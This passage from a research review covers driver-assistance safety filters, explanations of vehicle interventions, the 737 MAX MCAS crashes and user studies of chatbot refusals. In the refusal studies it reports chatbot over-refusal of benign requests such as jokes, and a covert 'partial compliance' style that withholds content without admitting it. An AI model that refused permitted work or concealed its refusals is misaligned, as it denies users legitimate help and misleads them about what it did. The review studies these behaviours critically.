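V(x) is the value of Q(x, u) for the safest available input, and as long as it is positive, there is still a way to stay safe. The simulator is too complicated to calculate either quantity exactly, so a neural network learned to estimate Q during more than three weeks of simulated driving. While running, the filter compares the driver's input with these estimates thirty times a second.

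The first filter, the last-resort filter, works like this:

1. If V(x) is above zero, the car does what the driver wants.
2. If V(x) has reached zero, the filter ignores the driver and applies the input with the highest Q(x, u).

The system leaves the driver completely free until the car reaches the boundary of safety, then takes full control, so the correction can be sudden and large.

The second filter, which Oh and colleagues call human-centred, looks for the input u closest to the driver's own that satisfies

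Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

Here γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and the researchers set it at 0.7. If V(x) is 10, the chosen input must leave a Q of at least 7. The filter does nothing if the driver's input would leave 8, but if it would leave 4, the filter changes it just enough to reach 7. The last-resort filter would allow both inputs, because V(x) is still well above zero. Under the second rule, the margin can fall from 10 to 7, then to 4.9, then to 3.4, and in theory it never drops below zero.

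The program finds the smallest correction by trying 2,000 inputs on a straight line between the driver's input and the safest policy's, then choosing the acceptable one closest to the driver's. A higher γ makes the filter act earlier. In tests with a computer driver instead of a person, higher values gave a smoother ride but changed the driver's input more.

The 83 participants were unpaid volunteers, mainly staff and students at Princeton University. Most could drive but had never raced. They all drove without help for the first five minutes and the last five. In the ten minutes between, the human-centred filter assisted 29 people, the last-resort filter assisted another 29, and 25 had no assistance. During an intervention, arrows on the screen showed which way the filter was changing the steering or braking and by how much, but not why.

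| | Human-centred filter | Last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time spent intervening | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average change to the driver's input | 0.184 | 0.305 |

The size of a change combines steering, throttle and brake, each on a scale from −1 to 1. The human-centred filter stepped in more often than the last-resort filter, yet drivers using it felt more in control. Their ratings of control did not differ significantly from those of people driving without help. They also rated the drive as smoother than the last-resort group did and were more satisfied than both other groups. Drivers using the last-resort filter felt less in control than they had in their first session.

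A driver's sense of control is a poor guide to how often a system intervenes. Small corrections may be harder to recognize, making it harder for drivers to tell whether the system intervened at all. They can then mistake the filter's corrections for their own skill. Lap times offer weak evidence of this. After losing their assistance, both assisted groups became slower on average while the unassisted group kept improving, but these differences were not statistically significant.

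The two filters kept drivers about equally safe. The human-centred filter significantly reduced how often people left the track compared with no help, but its small advantage over the last-resort filter could be due to chance. Neither filter significantly reduced collisions with the other car.

Participants also rated the assistant's trustworthiness, competence and predictability, but these ratings need more careful interpretation. The researchers had told everyone that they might receive AI help, so the 25 people in the unassisted group rated an assistant that had done nothing. Their answers must reflect what they expected of such a system or how well their own race had gone.

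Drivers with the human-centred filter rated their assistant as more trustworthy and competent than unassisted drivers rated an imaginary one. Ratings of the last-resort filter fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. Oh and colleagues suggest that this filter's jerky corrections made it seem less competent. That is plausible, but their results don't establish a difference in trust between the two filters.

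The last-resort filter did seem less predictable than no assistant at all, but that is to be expected, because an assistant that never acts can't surprise anyone. The measure was also unreliable. Participants rated two statements, that the assistant's actions were predictable and that they were sometimes surprising. Someone who agrees with the first should disagree with the second, but the answers barely followed that pattern (a reliability score of 0.175, where researchers usually want at least 0.7).

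Another pair of statements came closer to measuring whether people understood the interventions: "The AI Assistant's actions made sense to me" and "Sometimes, I couldn't figure out why the AI Assistant was taking actions." The reliability score was 0.562, which is still low. Oh and colleagues claim no advantage for either filter on this measure. Even a clear advantage would have shown only how drivers rated their own understanding, because Oh and colleagues did not ask them to name what had triggered a correction or to identify unnecessary corrections.

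### Feeling understood by a fixed controller

Drivers may take a push on the steering wheel as a message too, and infer more reasoning behind it than the machine has. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) asked 24 drivers to overtake a series of vehicles in a virtual-reality simulator. The car kept its own speed and could steer, but in every automated drive it failed to detect a motorcycle and headed towards it, so here the drivers had to override the machine.

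In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turn the same wheel, and each senses the other's force through it. In traded control, the automation gives up the steering when the driver pushes hard enough, then takes it back after the driver has relaxed for more than a second. Each person made four drives in each mode.

With shared control, drivers responded to the failure sooner, needed less peak force and kept further from a collision with the motorcycle. The response times are not quite comparable, because the researchers identified the start of a response differently in the two modes, but the larger safety margin also favors shared control.

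After each drive, participants rated statements such as "I felt that the automated vehicle understood my intentions". This rating was lower the more the driver and the automation had pushed against each other. But the automation did not understand anyone's intentions, since it followed a recorded path with fixed settings and never adapted to the driver. People felt understood when the path suited them and the wheel resisted little.

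The data supported only this one of the 15 predicted links between driving behaviour and ratings, although it is strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Less conflict at the wheel was not reliably linked to drivers' belief that *they* understood the *vehicle*. Contrary to one prediction, slower reactions were associated with a stronger sense of control. George and colleagues present these findings as preliminary because the participants were young and came from one university community.

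### Unexpected braking on real roads

Drivers on real roads can look for a cause outside the car. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analysed interviews with 99 users of a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision. The researchers searched the transcripts for passages that mentioned both a driving task and safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. For braking, the numbers of passages were:

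| What the driver expressed | Car braked as the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 19 | 7 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 21 |
| Trusted the car | 8 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 5 |

The 21 to 0 split is partly built into the method, because someone who complains that the car braked dangerously has also shown that it did not brake as they wanted. The seven passages in which people felt safe even though they thought the braking was wrong are more informative. One driver kept a foot near the accelerator to cancel any sudden braking, and another pressed the brake when the car slowed too late for a stop sign. These people felt safe because they could correct the car, and they did not need to know why it had braked to do that.

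Drivers judged braking by what they could see. One felt "completely safe" after the car braked hard behind another car that was also braking hard. Another did not fully trust the system because it might slam on the brakes for a pedestrian on a crosswalk. Whether such braking is a mistake depends on where the pedestrian is heading and how fast the car is going. Suryana and colleagues interviewed drivers but had no recordings from the cars, so they can show which interventions seemed wrong to drivers but not which ones were mistakes.

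A lane change is easier to check than emergency braking. One user was impressed when the car moved into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. The interviewees had joined a test programme and agreed to talk about it, so they were probably more interested in the technology and more forgiving of it than most owners.

### A system missing from the manual

Being ready to take over helps less when people don't know which system they are taking over from. Boeing added a system called MCAS to its 737 MAX to adjust how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

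In October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta while several other warnings were active. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, but the crew did not identify the cause, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The crew were trained airline pilots, but their manual did not describe MCAS, so practice with the systems it did describe could not have taught them to recognize it.

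The day before, another crew had the same problem in the same aircraft. They switched off the motor that moves the tail surface and landed safely. Like the pilots who could offer a fix on paper without explaining the event, they found the right action without knowing that MCAS existed. Their written report listed faulty instrument readings but did not mention that they had switched off the motor.

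Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the crash. In March 2019, another bad sensor signal triggered it on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. This time the crew switched off the motor that moved the tail surface, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the surface back by hand. All 157 people on board died.

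## What changes when a vehicle explains its intervention

The 737 MAX pilots had to deal with a system that nobody had told them about. Carmakers can avoid that by having the car announce what it is doing and why. In *What's Happening* (2025), a survey of 30 people about self-driving cars, 27 believed that their trust would improve significantly if the car could explain its actions. Such predictions can be wrong, and in simulator experiments explanations raised trust only under some conditions. Few of those experiments tested whether anyone understood the car better.

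### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

The classic experiment comes from Stanford University. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, put 64 students with driving licences in a simulator built from part of a Ford Mustang. The students drove a 12 km course themselves, but the car braked automatically when something like debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. A voice alert came about a second ahead of the braking. What it said depended on the group:

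| | Without the reason | With the reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the action** | No message | "Obstacle ahead" |
| **With the action** | "Car is braking" | "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" |

This two-by-two design separates the effect of naming the action from the effect of giving a reason, and shows whether one depends on the other.

Koo and colleagues measured collisions, speeding, traffic light violations, missed stop signs, driving time and how often the car strayed over the edge of the road. Only the last differed significantly between groups. Students who heard only the action, "Car is braking", strayed 2.81 times on average, against 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. Hearing only the reason, "Obstacle ahead", led to safer driving than hearing only the action, but not to safer driving than hearing no message.

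It is odd for a message about braking to affect steering. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made students feel the car was in charge, so they became passive about the steering too. That could be right, but the experiment did not measure who the students thought was in charge. The result could also be due to chance. Its p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the messages had no effect) works out at about 0.011, and correcting for the six measures raises it to about 0.065, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

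Students also rated how well the words "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" described the car. This "machine acceptance" score was 24.32 when the car gave a reason and 21.35 when it didn't. Koo and colleagues describe the score as an average of ratings from 1 to 10, but such an average can't exceed 10, so it must be a total out of 40. The difference is then about three-quarters of a point per word. "Dominant" is also an odd measure of acceptance, since a driver who resented the car might call it dominant too.

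The results on emotion are harder to use. According to the text, students felt worst when they heard the action and the reason together, and best when they did not hear the action. Higher scores are supposed to mean more positive feelings, but the printed score is 15.57 for the group that felt worst and 11.75 for the group that felt best. Perhaps the researchers printed the totals before reversing the scale. The p-value is also wrong. The paper reports it as below 0.001, but the test statistic corresponds to about 0.02. The conclusion that a full explanation upsets drivers therefore needs better evidence.

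The experiment measured the students' attitudes and driving, not their understanding, although the paper's subtitle uses that word. Nobody asked the students what had triggered the braking or when the car would brake next. The car also braked only for real hazards, and the students knew that it would intervene only for safety. Because the car never braked by mistake, the experiment could not show whether a reason helped students tell good braking from bad, and announcing "Obstacle ahead" might have gained just as much acceptance for a car that braked for shadows.

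*Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving* (Dixon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 participants in a simulated car that could block the driver's input or take control away entirely. Participants then read a text message about the intervention. Messages that gave the reason improved understanding, trust and appropriate reliance more than messages about who had control, which agrees with Koo and colleagues' preference for reasons. But the driving situation influenced how people judged the car's behaviour much more than the wording did. This is to be expected if drivers mostly judge an intervention by looking at the road, as the Tesla users did when their cars braked.

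### A reason before or after the action

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations that gave people more than a second's notice. Each of the 32 participants took four drives of six to eight minutes in a simulated car that drove itself. Each drive included three unexpected events, such as a police vehicle approaching or a change of route. On one drive the car gave no explanation. On another it gave its reason seven seconds before it acted, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third it gave its reason within a second after acting, as in "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." On the remaining drive it gave its reason and then asked for permission.

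Trust was significantly higher when the reason came first than on any of the other drives. When the researchers averaged the drives with early and late reasons, trust was no higher than with no explanation. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the drives. The study did not test understanding, and it could not measure driving behaviour because nobody had to drive.

Asking for permission had mixed effects. Participants rated the car that asked as less intelligent than the one that announced its reason and went ahead, and they gave it lower trust scores on the questionnaire. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, they ranked those two about equally. Du and colleagues suggest that participants may have defined trust differently from the questionnaire, whose measure included competence and predictability.

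The comparison of early and late reasons has two weaknesses. The drives contained largely different events, and the truck that stopped abruptly appeared only on the drive with late reasons, which may have made that drive feel less safe. The early messages also warned people that something was about to happen, so a warning without a reason, such as "Slowing down in seven seconds", might have worked equally well.

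Du and colleagues wanted to explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Several had found that messages given in advance improved people's attitudes to the car. In the exception, an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2018), the car asked the driver to take over and gave its reason afterwards. Half of the 40 participants received explanations, and each participant experienced three takeovers. The explanations did not increase trust or acceptance. Participants who received them rated their understanding of the system and the takeovers higher, but this was only a self-rating.

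In that experiment, trust fell after a takeover caused by roadworks in the group that received explanations, but stayed the same in the other group. The explanation may have revealed a limit, since a driver who learns that the car can't handle ordinary roadworks has good reason to trust it less. If so, the explanation was useful because it lowered trust, though a researcher who counted only increases in trust as success would have called it a failure.

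The effect of speaking the reason rather than writing it is less clear. *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?* (Avgousti, 2025) compared the two with 36 people in virtual reality. People trusted the car somewhat more when the reasons were spoken, but the difference was not significant, and a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect. Some drives also included buttons for influencing the car. People who liked the buttons trusted the car more, but they may have liked the buttons because they were already happy with the car.

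### Explaining a takeover to a distracted driver

In a takeover, the car hands control back to someone who may not have been watching the road, so any explanation competes with the driving for their attention. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) separated early warning from the reason for the takeover, which Du and colleagues had combined. The 23 participants, aged 21 to 29, played a number puzzle on a tablet while a simulated car drove towards a construction zone, with another vehicle behaving dangerously nearby. A beep 15 seconds before the zone told them to take over. In two of the four conditions, a spoken warning came 15 seconds before the beep.

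Participants tried all four conditions, ranked them from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) and rated how rushed they had felt on a 20-point scale:

| What the driver heard | Average rank | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Beep followed by the reason | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Early warning without a reason, then beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Early warning with the reason, then beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

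People wanted the extra time. Adding an early warning to the beep greatly improved its rank, while adding a reason to the early warning barely changed the rank. Giving a reason after the beep was not significantly better than the beep alone after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Time pressure was lowest by far with the early warning that gave no reason. This suggests that adding the reason undid much of the calming effect of the extra 15 seconds, although Wiehr and colleagues do not report a direct test between the early warnings with and without a reason.

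Interviews help explain the pattern. Thirteen people ranked the early warning with a reason highest, and many said it prepared them or focused their attention. But eight complained that it took too long or contained too much information. One person heard the beep and knew what to do, but said "then I forgot because the explanation distracted me". Another preferred the warning without a reason because it left them free to assess the situation themselves.

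Trust did not differ significantly between the four conditions. This is weak evidence that explanations have no effect on trust, because the pandemic reduced the sample below the planned 48 and each person tried each condition only once. The published comparison covers preferences and ratings, but not how well people took over.

Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, ran a larger online study, with 225 people, that included an objective measure. They compared eight ways of presenting information during a takeover with a version that displayed none. Participants rated the versions with information higher, but abstract information did not improve their objective situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening around the car. They watched on a monitor instead of driving, so the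 result is weak evidence of how they would have driven after a takeover. Still, the loan predictions showed the same pattern of higher ratings without better performance.

Messages from a vehicle can change how drivers behave. Wiehr and colleagues cite research in which early spoken and visual information about a suitable manoeuvre made drivers respond faster and left them more time before they would have hit an obstacle. This information helped them decide what to do next, but a driver can follow it without knowing why the car handed over control.

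### Showing what the car has detected

Passengers on a real road have more time to look at explanations because they don't have to take over driving. In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) used actual vehicles and mixed reality, which adds computer graphics to a view of the real surroundings. They compared displays of what the vehicle perceived, what it was paying attention to, and both together. They also compared showing the display constantly with showing it only in risky situations.

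Passengers rated usability, trust and safety higher when the vehicle displayed what it perceived. Their situation awareness also improved, and their mental effort did not increase. The display had these effects without explaining why the vehicle acted as it did. A passenger who sees that the car has detected a cyclist may not need to be told why it slows down. Unlike a message about braking, the display is also informative when the car does nothing. If a pedestrian is standing at the kerb and the display doesn't show them, the passenger can notice the omission before anything goes wrong.

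A display can also draw people's eyes off the road, as the boxes around detected objects did for some drivers in the simulator. Kim and colleagues suggest using the estimated traffic risk to decide when to show an explanation, particularly when passengers are overwhelmed with information. That would reduce clutter, but explanations would then appear only when the car's own estimate called for them. If the car failed to detect a danger, it would probably underestimate the risk and show no explanation.

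### Wrong explanations for correct driving

The explanations so far were accurate. To test the effect of wrong ones, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (*What Did My Car Say?*, 2024) showed 232 Americans, with an average age of 23.6, short videos from inside a simulated self-driving car. Each person watched nine scenes three times, with a different explanation each time. In one scene, the car braked for a pedestrian. The accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second gave the wrong reason, a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. A third also gave the wrong action, merging right.

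The driving was identical in all three versions, and in every scene that the researchers analysed it was safe and lawful. Even so, wrong explanations lowered every rating:

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
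| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

People disliked wrong explanations, and hearing one also lowered their confidence in the car's driving, even though they had just watched it drive correctly. That confidence fell by about another half a point when the announced action would have caused a crash.

Whether people were making a mistake depends on where the explanation comes from. If the system that drives the car also produces the explanation, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist is evidence of poor perception, and it makes sense to worry about the next decision. If a separate program writes the explanation, the same error is much weaker evidence about the driving. The participants could not tell which was the case. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the two systems, so that passengers can see that the car still drives well when the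 explanation fails. They warn that this could mislead people if the systems are connected.

The errors did not seem to affect participants' general trust in self-driving cars, which they rated before and after the videos. The only significant change was that participants felt less able to understand why such cars make their decisions. So a car's wrong explanations can make people reluctant to rely on it in a particular situation without changing their general trust in self-driving cars.

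Kaufman and colleagues did not include a version without explanations, so their results cannot show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. Participants also saw each scene three times, which made the errors stand out more than they would on an ordinary journey, and they chose whether to rely on the car while sitting safely at a screen. The experiment included no bad driving, so it could not test whether a convincing explanation makes bad driving look better. This may happen if wrong explanations make good driving look worse, and it is the missing case that matters most for oversight.

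People can only react to errors they notice. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) reports a small study in which 20 people judged answers about five road scenes. The answers came from LLaVA, an AI model that answers questions about images. Some questions contained a false assumption, such as asking why the car was turning right when it was going straight, and the model got those wrong. Participants spotted the error in 97 of 100 judgements. This is a best case, because the researchers had told them what the car was really doing and the errors contradicted it. A false reason for something the car really did would be harder to catch.

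LLaVA also explained driving that it did not control, giving plausible reasons for what had happened in scenes from recordings of real traffic. Participants accepted 78 of 100 of its answers to ordinary questions, but they could judge only whether each reason fitted the scene, not whether it had actually caused the driver's action. A passenger in a self-driving car is in the same position whenever the stated reason is something visible through the windscreen.

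### Message length and the seconds available

All 20 of those participants wanted explanations before a manoeuvre, and the experiments on timing support them. The car does not always have that time. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, the messages in these experiments take roughly this long:

| Message | Words | Speaking time | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Obstacle ahead" | 2 | 0.8 s | About 1 s before braking |
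| "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" | 7 | 2.8 s | About 1 s before braking |
| Warning of an oversized vehicle | 6 | 2.4 s | 7 s before the action |
| Reason for a takeover, including another car's erratic driving | 35 | 14 s | 15 s before the construction zone |

By this estimate, Koo and colleagues' longest message was still playing when the car began to brake. The takeover message filled almost all the time drivers had to put down the tablet and take the wheel, which probably explains why some of them found it distracting. Those drivers heard the message in German, so the word count is only a rough guide to how long it lasted.

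Many takeovers allow even less time. A review of 25 studies, cited by Wiehr and colleagues, found that drivers had an average of 6.4 seconds to take over and reacted in about three. That leaves time for a message of about eight words if the driver hears all of it before reacting. But in another study they cite, drivers needed around 40 seconds to regain stable control. Cars can sometimes give more notice, because a map can show roadworks well in advance, but Wiehr and colleagues concede that no system can predict half a minute ahead that someone will run a red light.

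Another advantage of short messages for the manufacturer is that they are harder to get wrong. "Obstacle ahead" is true whether the car has detected a pedestrian or a cyclist, so drivers would not have noticed the mistake that so reduced people's confidence in Kaufman and colleagues' car. But drivers can check a more specific message against the road, if they have time to look.

A car could work around the time limit by giving a few words during the intervention and the full reason after it has stopped. Du and colleagues' results suggest that a late reason won't increase trust much. It might still help a driver recognize the same situation next time. Testing that would require a second drive with both justified and mistaken interventions, and a record of which ones the driver overrode.

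## How people interpret refusals by chatbots and robots

When a chatbot declines a request, the user usually has only the reply to go on, and several different parts of the system could have produced it. A driver has more evidence, because they can check a car's stated reason for braking by looking at the road. Researchers have measured in detail which refusals people dislike, but they have rarely asked people what they think caused a refusal.

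### Which refusals people mind least

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared four styles of refusal in two studies. One study covered requests the chatbot couldn't fulfil for technical reasons, and the other covered requests that a policy ruled out. The baseline style was a brief denial without a reason, and the other three were factual, opinionated and diverting. People found the brief denial more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style, but steering someone towards another topic doesn't tell them why the first request failed.

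*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the same refusal could be deserved or undeserved, depending on why the user was asking. The 480 participants, recruited online in the United States, used four simulated chatbots, one for each kind of risk: offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy. They sent each chatbot two prepared requests, and before each request they read the reason they were supposed to have for making it. For example, an identically worded request for classic jokes could come from someone compiling a light-hearted coffee table book or from someone who wanted to turn the jokes against a group of people.

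Each participant received full answers to four of the eight requests. The other four replies were a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal with an offer of something related, and what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance. A partially compliant chatbot gives general information about the topic, leaves out anything the person could act on, and never mentions that it is refusing.

Participants gave each reply ten ratings, across 3,840 exchanges in all. Every kind of refusal scored worse than a full answer. Partial compliance hurt ratings least, lowering the positive ones less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The other two kinds of refusal fell in between. Giving a reason improved ratings of transparency more than any other rating.

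The refusal that people accepted most readily was also the hardest to recognize. Zheng and colleagues describe an illusion of compliance. Someone who asks about a medicine and gets a vague paragraph may conclude that the chatbot knows little about it, or that there is little to know. Participants rated how far the chatbot had complied, but the main analysis uses those ratings to predict satisfaction, not to count how many people noticed that something was missing.

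The experiment also comes close to a test of discrimination, because participants knew the motive and could have approved of refusals only when it was harmful. But motive had a negligible effect on every rating, including how appropriately the chatbot had handled the ethics of the request. When the chatbot refused, people with a harmful motive reacted more negatively than people with a harmless one. This may reflect the role-play more than their judgement, since someone pretending to want abusive jokes has reason to call a refusal unhelpful. Zheng and colleagues also could not confirm that everyone stayed in role.

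The best predictor of the ratings was how well the reply matched what the participant expected. Participants rated that match themselves right after reading the reply, so it may partly reflect how much they liked it.

### Voting against refusals

People judge refusals even more harshly when the requests are their own. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a request and vote for one of two models' replies or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which correctly classified about 88% of the replies held back for testing. It sorts replies into five types, including ethical refusals, which decline on safety, legal or moral grounds; technical refusals, which cite a lack of ability or information; and disclaimers, which mention one of these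 limits but attempt the task anyway.

| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |

Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered a reply's chance of winning the comparison by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal lowered it by about 21, after adjusting for the models involved and for the length and relevance of both replies.

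Pasch suggests that people take a technical refusal as a limit of the system and an ethical refusal as a judgement on themselves. The wording of chatbot refusals gives this some support. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that these refusals start apologetically but then tend to present the matter as more morally serious.

Voters may instead have compared how useful the two replies were, without thinking about motives at all, and this would explain the votes equally well. If someone asks for today's gold price and one model replies that it has no live data, that refusal is the better reply if the other model made up a price. But a refusal to tell a joke has little value when the other model tells a good one. Pasch acknowledges that the votes do not show why people preferred one reply to another.

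Pasch's results also don't show whether voters could tell the two kinds of refusal apart. In one of his examples of an ethical refusal, a user asks how to hack a computer and the chatbot apologizes without giving a reason. The classifier could label this refusal because its input included the request as well as the reply. Voters would also have had to infer the reason from the request, and nobody asked them whether they did.

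Voters objected less to refusals when the request had been flagged as harmful. Pasch ran the refused requests through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as hate, violence and illegal activity. Of the requests that had drawn an ethical refusal, 70% were not flagged, and many of these were about things like light-hearted jokes or cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of comparisons when the request was flagged and 7% when it was not. They lost 43% of comparisons when it was flagged and 55% when it was not.

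That looks as if people can discriminate a little, but a dangerous request is also more likely to make both models refuse, and a refusal rarely loses to another refusal. The published comparison doesn't separate out the cases where both refused. Results also varied by subject, with refusals winning 15% of the time on illegal activity but only 5% on violence, even though the tool had flagged both.

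For ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length (a measure of how much the replies vary) went with a rise of nine percentage points in the chance of winning the vote. Staying close to the subject of the request also helped, by 1.6 points. A long refusal may include a reason, an alternative or some of what the person wanted, and we can't tell from length alone which of these won the vote. Length made no significant difference for technical refusals.

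### Refusals for lack of information

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), when the chatbot gave a reason for refusing, it said either that it could not find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. None of the refusals involved safety rules, and Pasch's voters treated ethical and technical refusals differently, so the results may not carry over to refusals on safety grounds.

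The 599 participants were American adults with an average age of 43. Nearly three-quarters used AI tools at least a few times a week, and 39% rated their own AI expertise as advanced, so they were probably more experienced than the general public. Each participant read replies to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some replies were true and some were plausible falsehoods that the researchers had prepared. Depending on the participant's group, zero, two or four of the replies were refusals.

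Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5:

| Group | True answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

When refusals were rare, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When they were frequent, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations make an occasional refusal more acceptable but can't make up for frequent refusals.

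Repeated wording might explain the difference just as well as the number of refusals. There were only two reasons, so people who saw two refusals read each reason once, while people who saw four read each one twice. An informative sentence can seem like a stock phrase when it is repeated. Varying the wording would have separated the two explanations.

Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals in every group that received refusals. This is understandable, because they did not know which answers were false and rated the false ones near the middle of the scale for accuracy (about 3.1 out of 5, against 3.9 for true answers). Most people prefer an answer that may well be right to no answer, particularly when nothing depends on it. With a medical question, the same preference could do harm. Nahar and colleagues also point out that developers use people's preferences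 to train models, which could teach a model to guess when it ought to decline.

Participants who saw the chatbot refuse to answer some questions rated its other answers as no more accurate than participants who saw no refusals did. They also rated the chatbot as no more confident in those answers, although people might be expected to reason that a system that declines when it is unsure must be fairly sure when it does answer.

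Participants in this experiment were right not to trust the remaining answers more after seeing refusals. The researchers had assigned the refusals to questions by rotation, and half of the remaining answers were false however many refusals a person saw. If a system does decline when it is unsure, people who ignore its refusals would miss useful evidence. Finding out whether people learn to use that evidence would take a different experiment.

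Participants also differed in how much they wanted definite answers, which psychologists call the need for cognitive closure. Those who scored high rated a chatbot that never refused 0.41 points better overall than one that sometimes did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, rating true answers 0.72 points more accurate, compared with 0.93 points for people who scored low. A company that removed refusals to please these users would expose them to false answers, which they are more likely than other users to believe.

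Across all participants, though, overall ratings of the chatbot did not differ significantly between the five groups, which suggests that people can dislike a refusal without thinking less of the system.

### What ratings and votes leave unknown

In all four studies, people disliked bare refusals and liked being offered something useful instead. The findings don't show whether anyone identified the cause of a refusal. Wester and colleagues report ratings of qualities such as frustration and usefulness. Zheng and colleagues collected ten ratings, none of them about the cause. Pasch had only votes, and Nahar and colleagues asked about satisfaction, accuracy, confidence and general impressions of the AI.

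How much users like a refusal doesn't show how well they understand it. A user may like a refusal without knowing that a filter wrote it, that different wording would have got through, or that the chatbot misread the request. Users may also hate a refusal they understand perfectly.

Researchers could test whether people can tell why a chatbot refused by borrowing the method used with the robot that failed to make coffee. They would build a chatbot and control the cause of each refusal, such as a filter that reacts to a single word or a model that evaluates the whole request. Participants would pick the cause from a list and then try to rewrite the request so that the chatbot answered it. Some refusals would need to be mistakes, which participants would try to identify. Such a study would not be difficult, but none of these four studies did this. Zheng and colleagues came closest with their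 harmful and harmless motives.

### What people believe after a refusal

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied refusals experienced by people who use chatbots for mental health support. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the surveyed users had been refused while seeking support. The sample is far too small to show how common any belief about refusals is, but the interviews show what kinds of belief people form.

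Several users took a refusal as a judgment of them. Tang and colleagues note that users often paid less attention to a refusal's literal meaning than to whether it implied that they were at fault. One woman said she felt ashamed the first time, as if she had brought up something improper. She preferred the companion app Replika, which apologized that it was "still learning how to talk about this topic". That wording moves the blame from the user to the system, and it would be just as soothing if it were false.

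A man told a chatbot that one drink now tired him more than several had when he was young. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He seems to have correctly identified what triggered the refusal, since he complained that the chatbot had mistaken a chat about ageing for a medical question. But he also began to wonder whether it was still on his side and what would happen to the information he had given it, although nothing in the reply concerned privacy.

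Another user, who discussed spiritual practices with ChatGPT, had been thinking about uses of a prayer when a reply appeared saying that the chatbot couldn't break curses. The user attributed the reply to a separate safety model, because blunt refusals sounded corporate to them and different from the rest of the conversation. They may be right, but the interviewers couldn't check, and a change of tone is weak evidence because a single model can also switch to stock phrases it learned in training.

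Users could at least tell when a chatbot refused bluntly. Softer refusals, in which the chatbot keeps talking but steers away from the subject, were harder to spot. The woman who had felt shame came to prefer blunt refusals for this reason, even though they hurt more. With a blunt refusal, she said, "you understand something you said is tripping the system". She called soft refusals camouflage, and thought they might feel gentler to newcomers but made it harder to work out what was going on.

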